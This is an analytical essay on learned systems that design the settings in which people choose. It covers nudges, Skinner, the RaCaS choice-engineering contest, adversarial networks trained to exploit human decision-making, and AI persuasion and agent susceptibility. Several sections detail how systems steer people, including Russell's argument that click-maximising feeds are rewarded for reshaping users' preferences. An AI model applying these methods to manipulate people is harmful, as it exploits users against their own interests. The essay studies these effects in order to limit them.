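# Letting learned systems design the environments in which people choose

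## What it means for a learned system to design the settings in which people choose

A choice environment is everything about a setting that affects what people choose: the options, their order, what happens if people do nothing, the timing, the prompts and the rewards. Every setting has one, planned or not. Behavioural design means arranging a choice environment to change what people do. Shopkeepers, teachers and tax offices have always done some of this by hand. Learned systems now do much of it in video feeds, chat assistants, health apps and online markets. A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting data or feedback rather than from rules that someone wrote one by one.

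The textbook case is a cafeteria. The food has to be in some order, and if the manager puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake, more customers take fruit. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used this example in *Nudge* (2008), the book that popularised the term. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, quotes their definition of a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Removing the cake or doubling its price would not meet this definition, but putting the fruit in front does, because customers can still take the cake at the same price.

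A screen run by a learned system is roughly like a cafeteria counter that records what each customer takes and can rearrange itself between customers. An ordinary counter stays as the manager left it, but this one might have a separate layout for every regular by the end of the week, and neither the manager nor anyone else would have designed any of them.

### The learning loop

Suppose a woman using a video app wants to be asleep by midnight, and she finishes a video at 23:40. The software uses its record of what she has watched and when she stopped on other nights, along with the current time, to decide which video to show next, whether it starts automatically, and whether to display a line of text suggesting that she stop. It then logs whether she watches or closes the app. Training adjusts the rule that produced the screen, so that screens that drew the desired response from people like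 her appear more often. This whole cycle, including the training update, can repeat dozens of times in one evening.

It produces evidence only about arrangements the app has tried. If the app has never suggested stopping at 23:45, its records can't show whether she would have taken the suggestion. Engineers therefore often make such systems occasionally try something other than their current best guess, so some experimenting on users is part of normal operation.

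Yeung, a legal scholar, compares a speed hump with Google Maps to show how learned systems differ from older kinds of design. Neither compels the driver. But the hump slows ambulances as well as speeding cars, because its design is fixed once it is built. When a driver ignores a turn that Google Maps suggested, the software works out new guidance from the car's position and live traffic data. Yeung describes three directions of feedback in such systems. First, a person's behaviour reshapes that person's own choice environment. Second, data go back to the operator (the organisation that runs the system and sets its aim), which can store them and use them for other purposes. Third, trends across the whole population reshape the environment for each individual, so what the user of the video app sees at 23:40 depends partly on what strangers did at that time.

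In all this, the person still makes the choice. Yeung distinguishes such guidance from automated decisions, as when a lender's software approves or rejects a loan application without human intervention. The two raise different problems, and the video app is a case of guidance.

### What training makes the system increase

The system's rule for what to do in each situation is its policy, usually written $\pi$. Given a record $s$ of the person and the moment, the policy picks an arrangement $a = \pi(s)$. The response earns a score $r$, such as the number of minutes watched. The objective is the quantity that training makes the system increase, and in the simplest case it is the expected sum of scores over the next $H$ steps:

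$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{H-1}\,]$$

$H$ is the optimisation horizon, or how far into the future the system counts reward when it chooses an action. With $H = 1$, the system counts only the response to the present screen. With a large $H$, it can still choose a screen that brings little reward now if that screen leads to high reward next week.

Somebody has to decide what goes into $r$, and logs seldom record what people really want. Operators therefore use a proxy signal, a measurable stand-in such as watch time or a survey answer. The most common proxy signals measure engagement, which is recorded use such as clicks, views, replies and time spent. Engagement data arrive within seconds, cost almost nothing to collect and exist for every user. Information about whether the user slept well arrives the next morning, if at all. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence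 Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports a more general objection by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that nobody can list every goal, exception and caveat that matters and give each the right weight.

An invented example shows how changing only the horizon and the score can change which video the app offers. At 23:40 the app can offer a comic sketch, which people watch for 6 minutes on average, or the first episode of a serial, which they watch for 4 because many give up on it. If the app maximizes viewing time over one video, it offers the sketch. Now suppose that within a week the sketch leads to 10 further minutes of viewing and the serial to 30. If the app maximizes viewing time over the week, it offers the serial, because the totals are 16 minutes for the sketch and 34 for the serial. Finally, suppose that 20 of the serial's 34 minutes fall after midnight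 and none of the sketch's do. If the score subtracts each minute after midnight instead of adding it, the serial scores 14 − 20 = −6, and the app offers the sketch, which still scores 16. The user, the videos and the responses are the same in all three cases.

### Three degrees of delegation

"The algorithm designs the feed" can mean several things, which differ in how much of the feed a person has looked at before users see it.

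At the lowest degree, a human writes the design and a system tests it. A designer at the video app drafts two versions of a bedtime reminder, software shows each to a random share of users, and the operator keeps the version with the better figures. Operators routinely run such comparisons, known as A/B tests. The best known is a Facebook study that, as Yeung recounts, altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether the emotions in other people's posts changed what those users posted. Many people objected that Facebook had not told the users. The company defended the work as a way to make its service more relevant and engaging, and later announced a stricter internal review. People at Facebook had still chosen what to vary and could say exactly what it was.

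At the middle degree, a system picks among human designs. For example, people write reminders, and the software selects who gets which one and when. A comment in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a Facebook paper on adjusting notifications by deep reinforcement learning, a method that learns from scored trials and can take later scores into account. The ranked feeds of YouTube, TikTok and X are nominally at the same level, since people make the posts and the software orders them, but ordering may amount to more than picking among human designs. Ten videos drawn from a thousand candidates can form about $10^{30}$ different ordered lists, and no one at the operator has approved, or could have approved, the particular list that a user sees.

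At the highest degree, the system generates the design itself. When someone asks a chat assistant in 2026 for help choosing a phone contract, the assistant's model creates the choice environment as it answers, deciding which contracts to show, which to put first and which drawbacks to mention. In the video app, the system would write the reminder, choose when to send it and perhaps invent an alternative to reminders. Designers have begun to plan for this as a distinct role. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a blueprint for assistants that work through augmented-reality displays, lists "Choice Architect" among nine roles and illustrates it with a floating calendar that gently highlights recovery weeks and asks for confirmation before the user overrides a rest day. The blueprint also requires that the user can see what the system is doing and overrule it. It is a proposal, and its examples are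 illustrations rather than trials.

The operator can inspect less beforehand at each step: first two finished screens, then a menu of parts, and finally only the objective, the constraints and any samples someone thinks to draw. A careless objective does limited harm while a person still reads every design, but once the system writes the designs, most of the human intent behind them comes from the objective.

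### From Skinner to Russell

This ambition predates computers. In *Walden Two*, Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community, the founder, Frazier, explains what he calls behavioural engineering. Children of three or four are given a lollipop dusted with powdered sugar, so that a single lick will show, and may eat it later in the day if they have not licked it. The teachers first have them notice how they behave while looking at it. Then the lollipops are put out of sight, the children notice their relief, and a game distracts them. When the exercise is repeated a day or so later, they run to put the lollipops in their lockers. They have learned to control themselves by changing their surroundings, much as the user of the video app might leave her phone in the kitchen.

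Frazier insists that his team works out every such schedule by experiment and watches for unwanted effects. The narrator, himself a psychologist, does not quite believe him, and suspects that ten years were too short to establish most of these practices and that Frazier "was working on faith". It is odd that Skinner, who invented the scheme, included this suspicion in his own book. It also applies to many later systems.

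Two decades later, the behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner argued the case in nonfiction, in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971). People escape or attack control that hurts, but they don't resist control by pleasant means, so feeling free is a poor guide to whether one is free. His example is the state lottery, which can raise the same money as a tax, though almost nobody rebels against it. He thought the difficult cases were those where the reward comes at once and the harm later. Watching one more episode at 23:50 is such a case, because the viewer enjoys it immediately and is tired at seven in the morning. On Skinner's argument, an operator can't treat the absence of complaints as proof of satisfaction.

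Skinner thought the question of who controls the designer was badly framed. "The issue is not Who but What", according to the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 1* (2019). The Foundation's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 8* (2022) adds that preventing misuse requires examining the conditions under which the controller exercises control, not the controller's character. For the video app, it is therefore better to ask what the operator earns when the user stays up than whether its staff mean well. Skinner's own remedy, according to Time's *Skinner's Utopia*, was to make the controller a member of the group under control. Time's writer objected that this does not settle who decides what counts as a reward if people and their surroundings can be manipulated without limit. In a learned system, the person who sets the score $r$ makes that decision.

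Behavioural design extended to computers under the name "persuasive technology". In 1996 the behavioural scientist B. J. Fogg coined the word "captology", from "computers as persuasive technologies", for the study of interactive products built to change attitudes or behaviour, and he published a book on the subject in 2003. These products needed only a screen, whereas Skinner's approach had required a whole community and control over its nurseries. *Nudge*, published in 2008, brought behavioural design into government, and the British Cabinet Office had a dedicated team by 2010.

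Yeung joins these lines in the "hypernudge", a nudge that software personalises and keeps adjusting from live data. Her description is closer to an arrangement of many small nudges that shifts with feedback than to the one very strong push the word suggests. She worries about scale as much as precision. A speed hump acts on one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can act on millions of people at once, and she doubts that asking each of them to accept a privacy notice makes this influence legitimate.

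The designers discussed so far knew what behaviour they wanted. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell describes a case in which they might not. Suppose that an operator trains a feed to maximise the chance of a click. In a passage that *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* reproduces, Russell says that the real solution is to change the user's preferences so that her clicks become easier to predict, rather than to learn what she already likes. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. On this account, training the feed to maximise clicks would have been enough to produce these effects, even if nobody at the operator intended anything political.

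The person who opened the thread accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubts that existing ones did. Making people predictable is hard, and any gain from it would probably be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already like to click. Changing what someone wants is also different from telling her about something new. The serial in the example above raises later viewing, so a system with a long horizon favours it, but the user may have liked that sort of story all along. One reply proposes a useful test, which is to ask whether training would still select the same feed if extreme content left people no more predictable than before. The commenter guesses that it would, since extreme content gets clicks in the short term anyway. If that is right, Russell's explanation is wrong, though the user is no better off.

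A system that scores each screen only by the immediate response is not rewarded for changing a user's tastes by next month, though it may still change them by accident. A system that plans ahead can be rewarded for that change, which is why the commenter who found Facebook's notification paper became more worried. The thread offers little beyond anecdote about what feeds have done to people's preferences, and Russell's political claims go well beyond anything in it. His logical point is better supported, because one can prove that some objectives reward changing people, whatever the feeds of 2019 were doing.

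### The order of the work

Making the video app serve its user, and not merely keep her watching, takes several steps. Their order matters because each step uses the results of earlier ones.

1. Estimate how far the system can steer people. If the arrangement of the screen moves her bedtime by two minutes, the rest is hardly worth the expense; if it moves it by an hour, it is.
2. Decide whose judgement the objective should follow. The user who chose midnight over breakfast and the user who wants one more episode at 23:55 are the same person, and they disagree. The operator may have a third view.
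3. Choose signals that stand for that judgement. Watch time will not do by itself. A question the next morning might, if she answers it.
4. Remove the reward for changing people. The app should not be able to score well by getting her to stop caring about midnight.
5. Build the system around the goal she has set, which means settling what it may do at 23:40 and what it must leave alone.
6. Where one arrangement has to serve many people, as in a shared household account or an online market, learn rules for the group and put them to its vote.
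7. Test what the system does to people, for instance by keeping a holdout group, a set of users who stay on an older or neutral version so that the others have something to be compared with.
8. Correct the system once it is in use and its faults have begun to show.
9. Keep the goal open to revision over the years. She may take a job with night shifts, or come to think that midnight was her mother's idea of a bedtime, and an app that has spent three years fitting itself to the old goal could make it harder for her to notice.

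## Measuring how far such a system can steer people

Influence shows up only in a comparison. Let $\bar b(\pi)$ be the average behaviour of users under a policy $\pi$, for instance the average time at which users of the video app fall asleep. The room to steer is then the distance between the extremes that the system could bring about with the means it has:

$$R = \max_{\pi} \bar b(\pi) - \min_{\pi} \bar b(\pi)$$

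An operator can find a lower bound on $R$ by building the strongest policies it can and measuring how far they steer people. It can't compute $R$ exactly, because that would mean trying every policy on people. Researchers have found lower bounds this way in simple games, where they control everything the player sees.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a contest to find the best algorithm for biasing human choices. A player chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it paid a reward, but never what the other option would have paid. An algorithm's score is the percentage of choices that go to a target option fixed in advance. On each trial the algorithm puts a reward behind one option, both or neither, but it must put exactly 25 rewards behind each option over the session.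 Without that rule the contest would be trivial, because the algorithm could put every reward behind the target. Neither option is therefore better than the other, and a player who clicks at random picks each half the time and collects 25 rewards on average.

The competition had two tracks. In the static track, competitors wrote the whole schedule beforehand, choosing from about $6 \times 10^{46}$ permitted schedules. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that used the player's choices and rewards so far to place the next rewards. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person faced one algorithm and received 40 cents plus one cent per reward.

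*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the highest-scoring algorithm, RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". At first the algorithm rewards every second click on the target. From the 12th trial it rewards every third click, later every fourth and then every fifth, and towards the end the intervals shorten again. A player who stays with the target can work out the pattern and follow it as it changes. If she tries the other option, the pattern stops until she has settled back on the target. The algorithm places the other option's rewards on trials where the pattern has led her to expect a reward at the target, so she is unlikely to choose the other option then. It puts any leftover rewards in the last trials.

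The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target on 69.8% of trials. Two slightly different versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result is unlikely to be luck. Since the options are interchangeable, the same program could presumably have led people to choose either one about 70% of the time, which makes $R$ about 40 percentage points in this game.

The players were trying to earn as much as they could, and the pattern reduced their earnings. Those who made 40% to 60% of their choices on the target found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. As a group, they earned no more than they would have by clicking at random. Under the other algorithms, even players outside the 40% to 60% range averaged 28.6. The loss builds on itself, because a player who seldom tries the other option, and tries it at the wrong moments, collects real evidence that it pays less. This leaves a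 gap in the player's own experience, like the one in the video app's logs, which had no information about arrangements the app had never tried.

### Intuition against quantitative models

RaCaS contains no mathematical model of learning. According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its designers, the designers got the idea when colleagues testing earlier schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic. Yet *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025), which reports the competition, concludes that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task.

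The two claims most likely concern different tracks. According to the 2019 announcement, the tracks would be judged separately. RaCaS ran in the dynamic track, and Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe an earlier preprint about the competition as covering the static track. Even among static schedules, modelling seems to have given only a small advantage. RaCaS's designers also entered a static schedule based on intuition, which reached roughly 64% and did not differ significantly from the first-place schedule.

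A comparison across the tracks doesn't settle the matter either. Each version of RaCaS beat the best static schedule by about five points. The reported test statistics suggest that about 131 players faced each version and 600 faced the static schedule. But only RaCaS could react to each player, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reacting from the effect of other differences between RaCaS and the schedule.

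Simulations in the 2019 announcement suggest that reacting adds about that much by itself. Dan and Loewenstein simulated players who follow Q-learning, a standard model in which a player keeps an estimate $Q$ of each option's reward and favours the option with the higher estimate. After each result $r$, the player updates the estimate by $Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$, where $\alpha$ sets how fast the player learns. A static schedule optimised for these players drew 64% of their choices to the target, and a dynamic one drew 70%.

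The same simulations show how much depends on having the right model. A rule of thumb reached 55% by putting the target's rewards first and the other option's last, on the grounds that early impressions matter. A schedule optimised for CATIE, a different model of human choice, reached only 53%, and its dynamic version 52%. Optimising for the wrong model therefore did worse than following a rule of thumb, and hardly better than chance. If a system fails to move people in a test, they may be hard to move or the team may have modelled them badly, and the test result alone doesn't distinguish the two.

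### Training an adversary on an imitation of people

One way to avoid choosing a model is to learn one from data. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) did this in three steps.

1. They fitted a recurrent neural network, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, to records of people playing a game under ordinary conditions. The result is an imitation player that predicts the next choice.
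2. They froze the imitation and trained a second network, the adversary, against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary scored a point whenever the imitation did what the researchers wanted. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with live players.
3. They put the adversary in front of new people. The imitation ran alongside and took in each person's actual choices, so that the adversary had a running summary of that person's history.

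The first task was the competition's own game. Using an imitation fitted to 484 people, the adversary got 157 new players to choose the target 70% of the time, almost exactly RaCaS's figure. Training also produced much the same strategy that RaCaS's designers had written by hand. The adversary gave a run of rewards at the target, made them less frequent once the player had settled there, and used up the other option's rewards while the player was choosing the target. With players who tended to alternate, it placed a reward on the other option just after they had tried that option and left.

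Against the model imitating humans, the adversary had reached 76.4%. No steering would give 50%, so the simulation overstated the effect on people by about a third. The adversary's success again depended on the model it was trained against. The adversary trained for humans reached only 55.2% against simulated Q-learners, and one trained for Q-learners reached 58.1% against the imitation of humans.

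The second task restricted the adversary much more than the first. Over 350 trials, players had to press a key when they saw one shape and not press it when they saw another, and 90% of the trials called for a press. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and did not see how the individual player responded. The 139 players who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect was real but small, and the comparison left out anyone who made 32 or more errors.

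In the third task, the human player was an investor who received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send any part to a trustee. The experimenter tripled what the investor sent, and the trustee chose how much of the tripled amount to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to maximise its own total and another to minimise the gap between the two players' totals. The first returned a lot early on, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The second produced a smaller gap than either the first or the random trustee. The two trained trustees shared the same method and the same kind of data about people, and differed only in their objective. An estimate of a system's influence therefore can't show whether that influence will be good or bad for anyone.

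Averages also hide large differences between people. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, reports that players' behaviour before any steering predicted their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60, and that 36% of players were resistant. It proposes using such patterns to detect steering in a running system, as part of testing after launch.

### Why ordinary nudges do so much less

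The evidence for nudges outside such games is much weaker. Psychologists usually express these effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people vary. RaCaS had a $d$ of 1.16. In the largest recent meta-analysis of ordinary nudges, Mertens and others pooled more than 440 effect sizes from over 200 studies, by the count in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, and concluded that nudging is effective. But journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, so pooling published studies overstates the average. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for this and found no remaining evidence that nudges work. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite the corrected average as $d = 0.04$, with a 95% credible interval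 from 0.00 to 0.14.

If the bedtimes of the video app's users have a standard deviation of one hour, a $d$ of 0.04 would move the average bedtime by 2.4 minutes, and a $d$ of 1.16 would move it by about 70 minutes. Whether the operator takes the problem seriously depends on which figure is closer to the true effect.

Publication bias explains part of the gap. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, a study of nudges to use the stairs, cites a comparison in which nudges moved behaviour by 8.7% on average in academic papers, but by only 1.4% in the work of "nudge units", the teams that run such programmes in practice. Other reasons matter more for learned systems. A player in the competition knows only what the algorithm lets her find out about the two options, has only a few cents at stake, and has no habits to fall back on, unlike an employee who walks past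 the stairs at work. The game also measures 100 choices per person, which averages out much of the noise in a single decision. And the competition reports the best of its entries, whereas a meta-analysis averages good and bad ideas together.

That last difference is also a reason to distrust the average of 0.04. The average covers very different interventions, which is why Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, ask when nudges work. Defaults, meaning what happens if people do nothing, seem to be among the stronger interventions. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates their effect at $d = 0.58$, although from only 14 observations and with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. The best-known single case, cited by Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, had a still larger effect.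 Automatic enrolment in American retirement plans raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%. They also cite letters comparing households' electricity use with their neighbours', which cut consumption by about 2%. A system that can try many interventions and keep the ones that work will end up near the top of this range more often than near its average.

A learned feed is like the game in that it acts many times a day, sees each response and adjusts, but its users have habits, friends and schedules, as people do in the field. Its effect on any given behaviour probably lies somewhere between the two sets of results, though we can't tell where from either. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound because many details of RaCaS were arbitrary and tuning could improve it. That is fair for their game, but the figure isn't a lower bound for a shop or a video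 app.

### Persuasion in conversation

The methods described so far work without argument, but a chat assistant can also give reasons and answer a particular person's objections. In a June preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems changed attitudes more than ordinary people or elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, whose median career total was about 10,000 conversations. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

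The experiment also measured real donations, which are harder to fake than a survey answer. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 16.6 to 26.0 points (95% interval), while the canvassers raised them by 6.6. Participants rated the AI higher on all seven mechanisms that the researchers had expected to drive giving. These included giving concrete information about what a donation achieves, as well as less informative mechanisms such as stirring up emotion and anticipated regret.

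This is better evidence about current systems than the games are, since the models are recent and the outcome is money given away. However, it applies to people who stay for the whole conversation, and users can close a chat window more easily than they can escape the layout of a feed. Telling people what their donation would buy is also a different kind of influence from hiding rewards behind a pattern. Whether either counts as manipulation depends on whose judgement the objective should follow, but an operator has to know how large both effects are.

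### When an agent makes the choice

In 2026, someone who wants a phone contract can ask an AI agent to compare the offers and sign up. The arrangement of the page then influences the agent rather than the person.

In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave 14 language models a game that people had played in an earlier experiment. A table lists baskets of prizes with hidden values. The player can pay to uncover values one at a time and then chooses a basket. Some rounds offer a default basket, suggest a basket at random, or make one row cheaper to uncover, which is useful only if that row holds the most valuable prize.

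| Cue in the game of Cherep and colleagues | People who followed it | Models that differed most from people |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket | 88% | 94% to 100% |
| Random suggestion after a first choice | 25% | 42% to 77% |
| Cheaper row that is not the best one | 57% | 83% to 100% |

The default influenced people too. Without it, they chose the same basket 51% of the time. But taking the default was often sensible, because a simple rule had picked a better-than-average basket, and people's earnings rose from 161 to 175 points. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku took the default every time. A few models made the opposite mistake. For example, o3 Mini followed an early suggestion more often than people did but a late one only 7% of the time, although the timing did not affect the suggestion's value.

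The strongest reasoning models in the test, such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people, but this took a lot of computation. When a default was offered, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run at low reasoning effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. An operator or user who cuts back on reasoning therefore gets an agent that is easier to steer. Earnings would not have revealed the problem, because when the default was helpful, nearly all the models earned as much as people, including those that accepted it blindly.

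Results for newer models are more mixed. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents based on six models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, into a simulated online grocery store. Each agent bought one product from each of six categories. More reasoning made the agents less susceptible to defaults but more susceptible to social influence. The first effect appeared mainly in the providers' flagship models and the second mainly in their smaller ones. A more deliberate agent therefore does not necessarily protect its user from every kind of cue.

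Sellers may already be adapting to such agents. Frey and Ethayarajh examined over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They measured how much reading a listing helped a language model predict whether an AI agent would choose the product. This gain rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, more than 40% of the largest possible increase, while a study with human readers found little or no change. The data are observational, and sellers may simply have copied listings that sold well. Either way, an operator who tests a page only on people would miss the change.

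### Estimating influence before launch

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest a loop for designing experiments: build a model that imitates people, train the system against that model, test it on people, add the new data and repeat. They conjecture that the loop will often converge. With some additions, an operator can use it to estimate a system's influence before launch.

1. Choose a behaviour that users themselves would care about, and a unit. For the video app, this is bedtime in minutes, not the number of taps on a reminder. Measure it first under a neutral arrangement, such as a fixed screen that no system has tuned.
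2. List everything the system will be able to change, how often, and what it will see in return. The small effect in the key-pressing task came from an adversary that saw no responses, and says little about one that does.
3. Fit at least two different imitations of users to existing records, preferably ones in which the arrangement varied at random. An imitation is least reliable where the adversary pushes people into situations that the records don't contain.
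4. Train one adversary to push the behaviour as far as possible in each direction, and try each on the imitation it wasn't trained against. If the effect collapses, as it did between Q-learners and humans, treat a low estimate as a sign of a poor model.
5. Test the strongest adversaries on volunteers who have agreed to take part, with a limit on how far the test may push them. Record the spread across people as well as the average, and what the steering cost them.
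6. If agents will use the product on people's behalf, repeat the test with several agents at the reasoning settings that users can afford. Include cues that help, cues that hurt and cues that make no difference.
7. Report a range and plan for its upper end, because a system that continues to learn after launch will have far more data about its users than the test had.

Suppose the video app's volunteers fall asleep at 00:10 on average with the neutral screen, at 23:55 with the adversary that pushes for sleep, and at 00:50 with the one that pushes for viewing. The estimate of $R$ is then 55 minutes. Compared with the neutral screen, the adversaries can make people fall asleep 15 minutes earlier or 40 minutes later, so a mistaken objective could take more sleep from a user than a good one would add.

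## Deciding whose judgement the objective should follow

If an app can make people fall asleep 15 minutes earlier or 40 minutes later, its operator has to decide which would serve them. The wishes of the video app's user don't settle this, because they change. At breakfast she set midnight as her bedtime, at 23:55 she wants another episode, and at seven the next morning she may have a third opinion. The operator, meanwhile, earns more if she keeps watching. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed at least seven standards for when an arrangement serves a person, and these would lead to quite different objectives.

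### What people choose

The simplest standard is to take a user's choices at face value and assume that if she watched something, she wanted to watch it. Economists call a ranking inferred from choices "revealed preference". This standard keeps the operator from replacing her taste with its own, and engagement data already record her choices.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that behaviour reflects impulse, social pressure and addiction as well as people's values, and that it gives no way to separate them. Someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or her family is pushing her. If an operator counts compulsive scrolling as satisfaction, its figures will look good while a user's friendships deteriorate.

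Defenders of the standard can filter the choices before applying it. Some welfare economists leave out choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, and others correct for known biases. But as Edelman and colleagues point out, the choices themselves can't settle which conditions count as ancillary. The filter therefore relies on a second, unstated standard.

In ordinary cases, it hardly matters whose judgement the objective follows. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues at length against treating preferences as the target for AI systems, but accepts a single learned score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. Choosing between two comedies at eight in the evening is probably such a task, but choosing between a comedy and sleep is harder because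 the user herself disagrees with some of her choices.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* proposed that a nudge should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". People can judge their own choices to be bad. At a dinner party, Thaler noticed his guests filling up on cashew nuts and took the bowl to the kitchen. They could have followed it there, but they thanked him for removing it.

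The economist Robert Sugden argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016) that this phrase covers two different ideas. He accepts the cashew case, because the guests themselves felt they were giving in to temptation. But Thaler and Sunstein also apply the phrase to people who see nothing wrong with what they do, such as a man who eats a high-fat diet for years and considers it sensible. This man is choosing badly "as judged by himself" only if we credit him with the judgement he would reach with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In practice an expert supplies that judgement, which is the paternalism the phrase seemed to rule out.

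Sugden suspects that cases like the cashews are fairly rare. He imagines asking a cafeteria customer, Jane, why she takes cake against dietary advice, and lists eight answers she might give. One is "I can't resist the temptation." Others are that great age doesn't appeal to her, that she will change her diet in a few years, or that her thin grandparents died young anyway. He adds that Jane might break her resolution and not mind, because she doesn't believe in being obsessive about resolutions. The user of the video app could say the same at 23:55.

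Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replied with a small survey of about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, in which 70% said they had a self-control issue. He also said that the phrase "as judged by themselves" is meant to constrain what paternalists do, not to answer the charge of paternalism, which he and Thaler accept in a mild form. A satnav, for example, is meant to choose a better route than the driver would, but to a destination the driver has picked.

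The survey is weak evidence. Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, noted that it asked about problems of any size, in any part of life, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", were themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrain them, such as the "panic button" that locks online gamblers out of their own accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. That figure is also weak evidence, because it leaves out gamblers who never found the button, and a weekly rate can add up to many people over a year. Still, counting how many people use such tools is the better kind of test, and an app can run it by offering a bedtime lock and recording how many people turn it on.

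### When the design shapes the judgement

Sunstein agrees that some cases are hard. Luke, who has heart disease and forgets his medicine, is glad of his doctor's text reminders, and he wanted to take the medicine all along. Thomas's case is harder, because he is seriously ill and unsure about an operation. He has the operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, and refuses it if the doctor stresses what he could lose by going ahead. He is content with his choice either way.

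Write $x \succ_d y$ for "a person placed in design $d$ judges $x$ better than $y$". Design $A$ is the doctor's advice to operate and design $B$ the advice not to. Then

$$\text{operation} \succ_A \text{no operation} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{no operation} \succ_B \text{operation}.$$

Each design produces the judgement by which it passes the test. Thomas approves of $A$, but he would have approved of $B$ too if the system had used it, so his approval is no reason to prefer $A$ to $B$.

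Sunstein answers that the criterion still rules out some designs, even where it can't identify a single best one. His example is Gretchen, who likes high-calorie lunches. When her employer moves the salads to the front, she eats salad and likes that too. If she had disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed the criterion. To choose among the designs that meet it, Sunstein would inquire directly into people's welfare, or look at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. He admits that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

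Sugden argues that Thomas may not even stay content with his choice. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. In Sugden's view, a nudge changes the context in which a person's preferences operate but not the preferences themselves, so a later context can reverse Thomas's judgement. His judgement can't be used to choose between contexts if it depends on which one he is in.

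Sunstein is right that the criterion excludes some designs, but it probably excludes fewer when a learned system creates them. A cafeteria manager tries a handful of layouts, and customers may well dislike one. A system that tries thousands and keeps those that users approve of afterwards will mostly keep designs that meet the criterion, including any that meet it because they changed the users. Designing objectives that don't reward such changes is a separate, technical problem. Approval collected only from people who live with a design therefore does almost nothing to justify it when a system has selected the design this way.

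Asking people who use each design to judge both partly solves this problem. Suppose some users have autoplay, which starts the next video unless they stop it, and others don't. If both groups say they prefer evenings without it, autoplay can't have produced the agreement, because only one group had it. If each group prefers what it already has, the case is like Thomas's, and the operator should not rely on its satisfaction scores. The comparison won't detect influences that both groups share, such as the rest of the app.

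The user's midnight bedtime has authority because at 23:55 she still regards staying up as a lapse, as the guests did with eating the cashews. It doesn't take priority just because she chose it first, at breakfast. Breakfast is a context too, and one that makes plans about sleep look rather good. If she has really changed her mind, the earlier goal has no better claim than the new one.

### What people would want if informed, and how they feel

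Another way to choose between contexts is to trust the one in which the person knows most. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes systems that try to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were better informed or had thought harder. In the video app example, she might not know that she falls asleep at 00:40 on nights when she starts an episode at 23:50.

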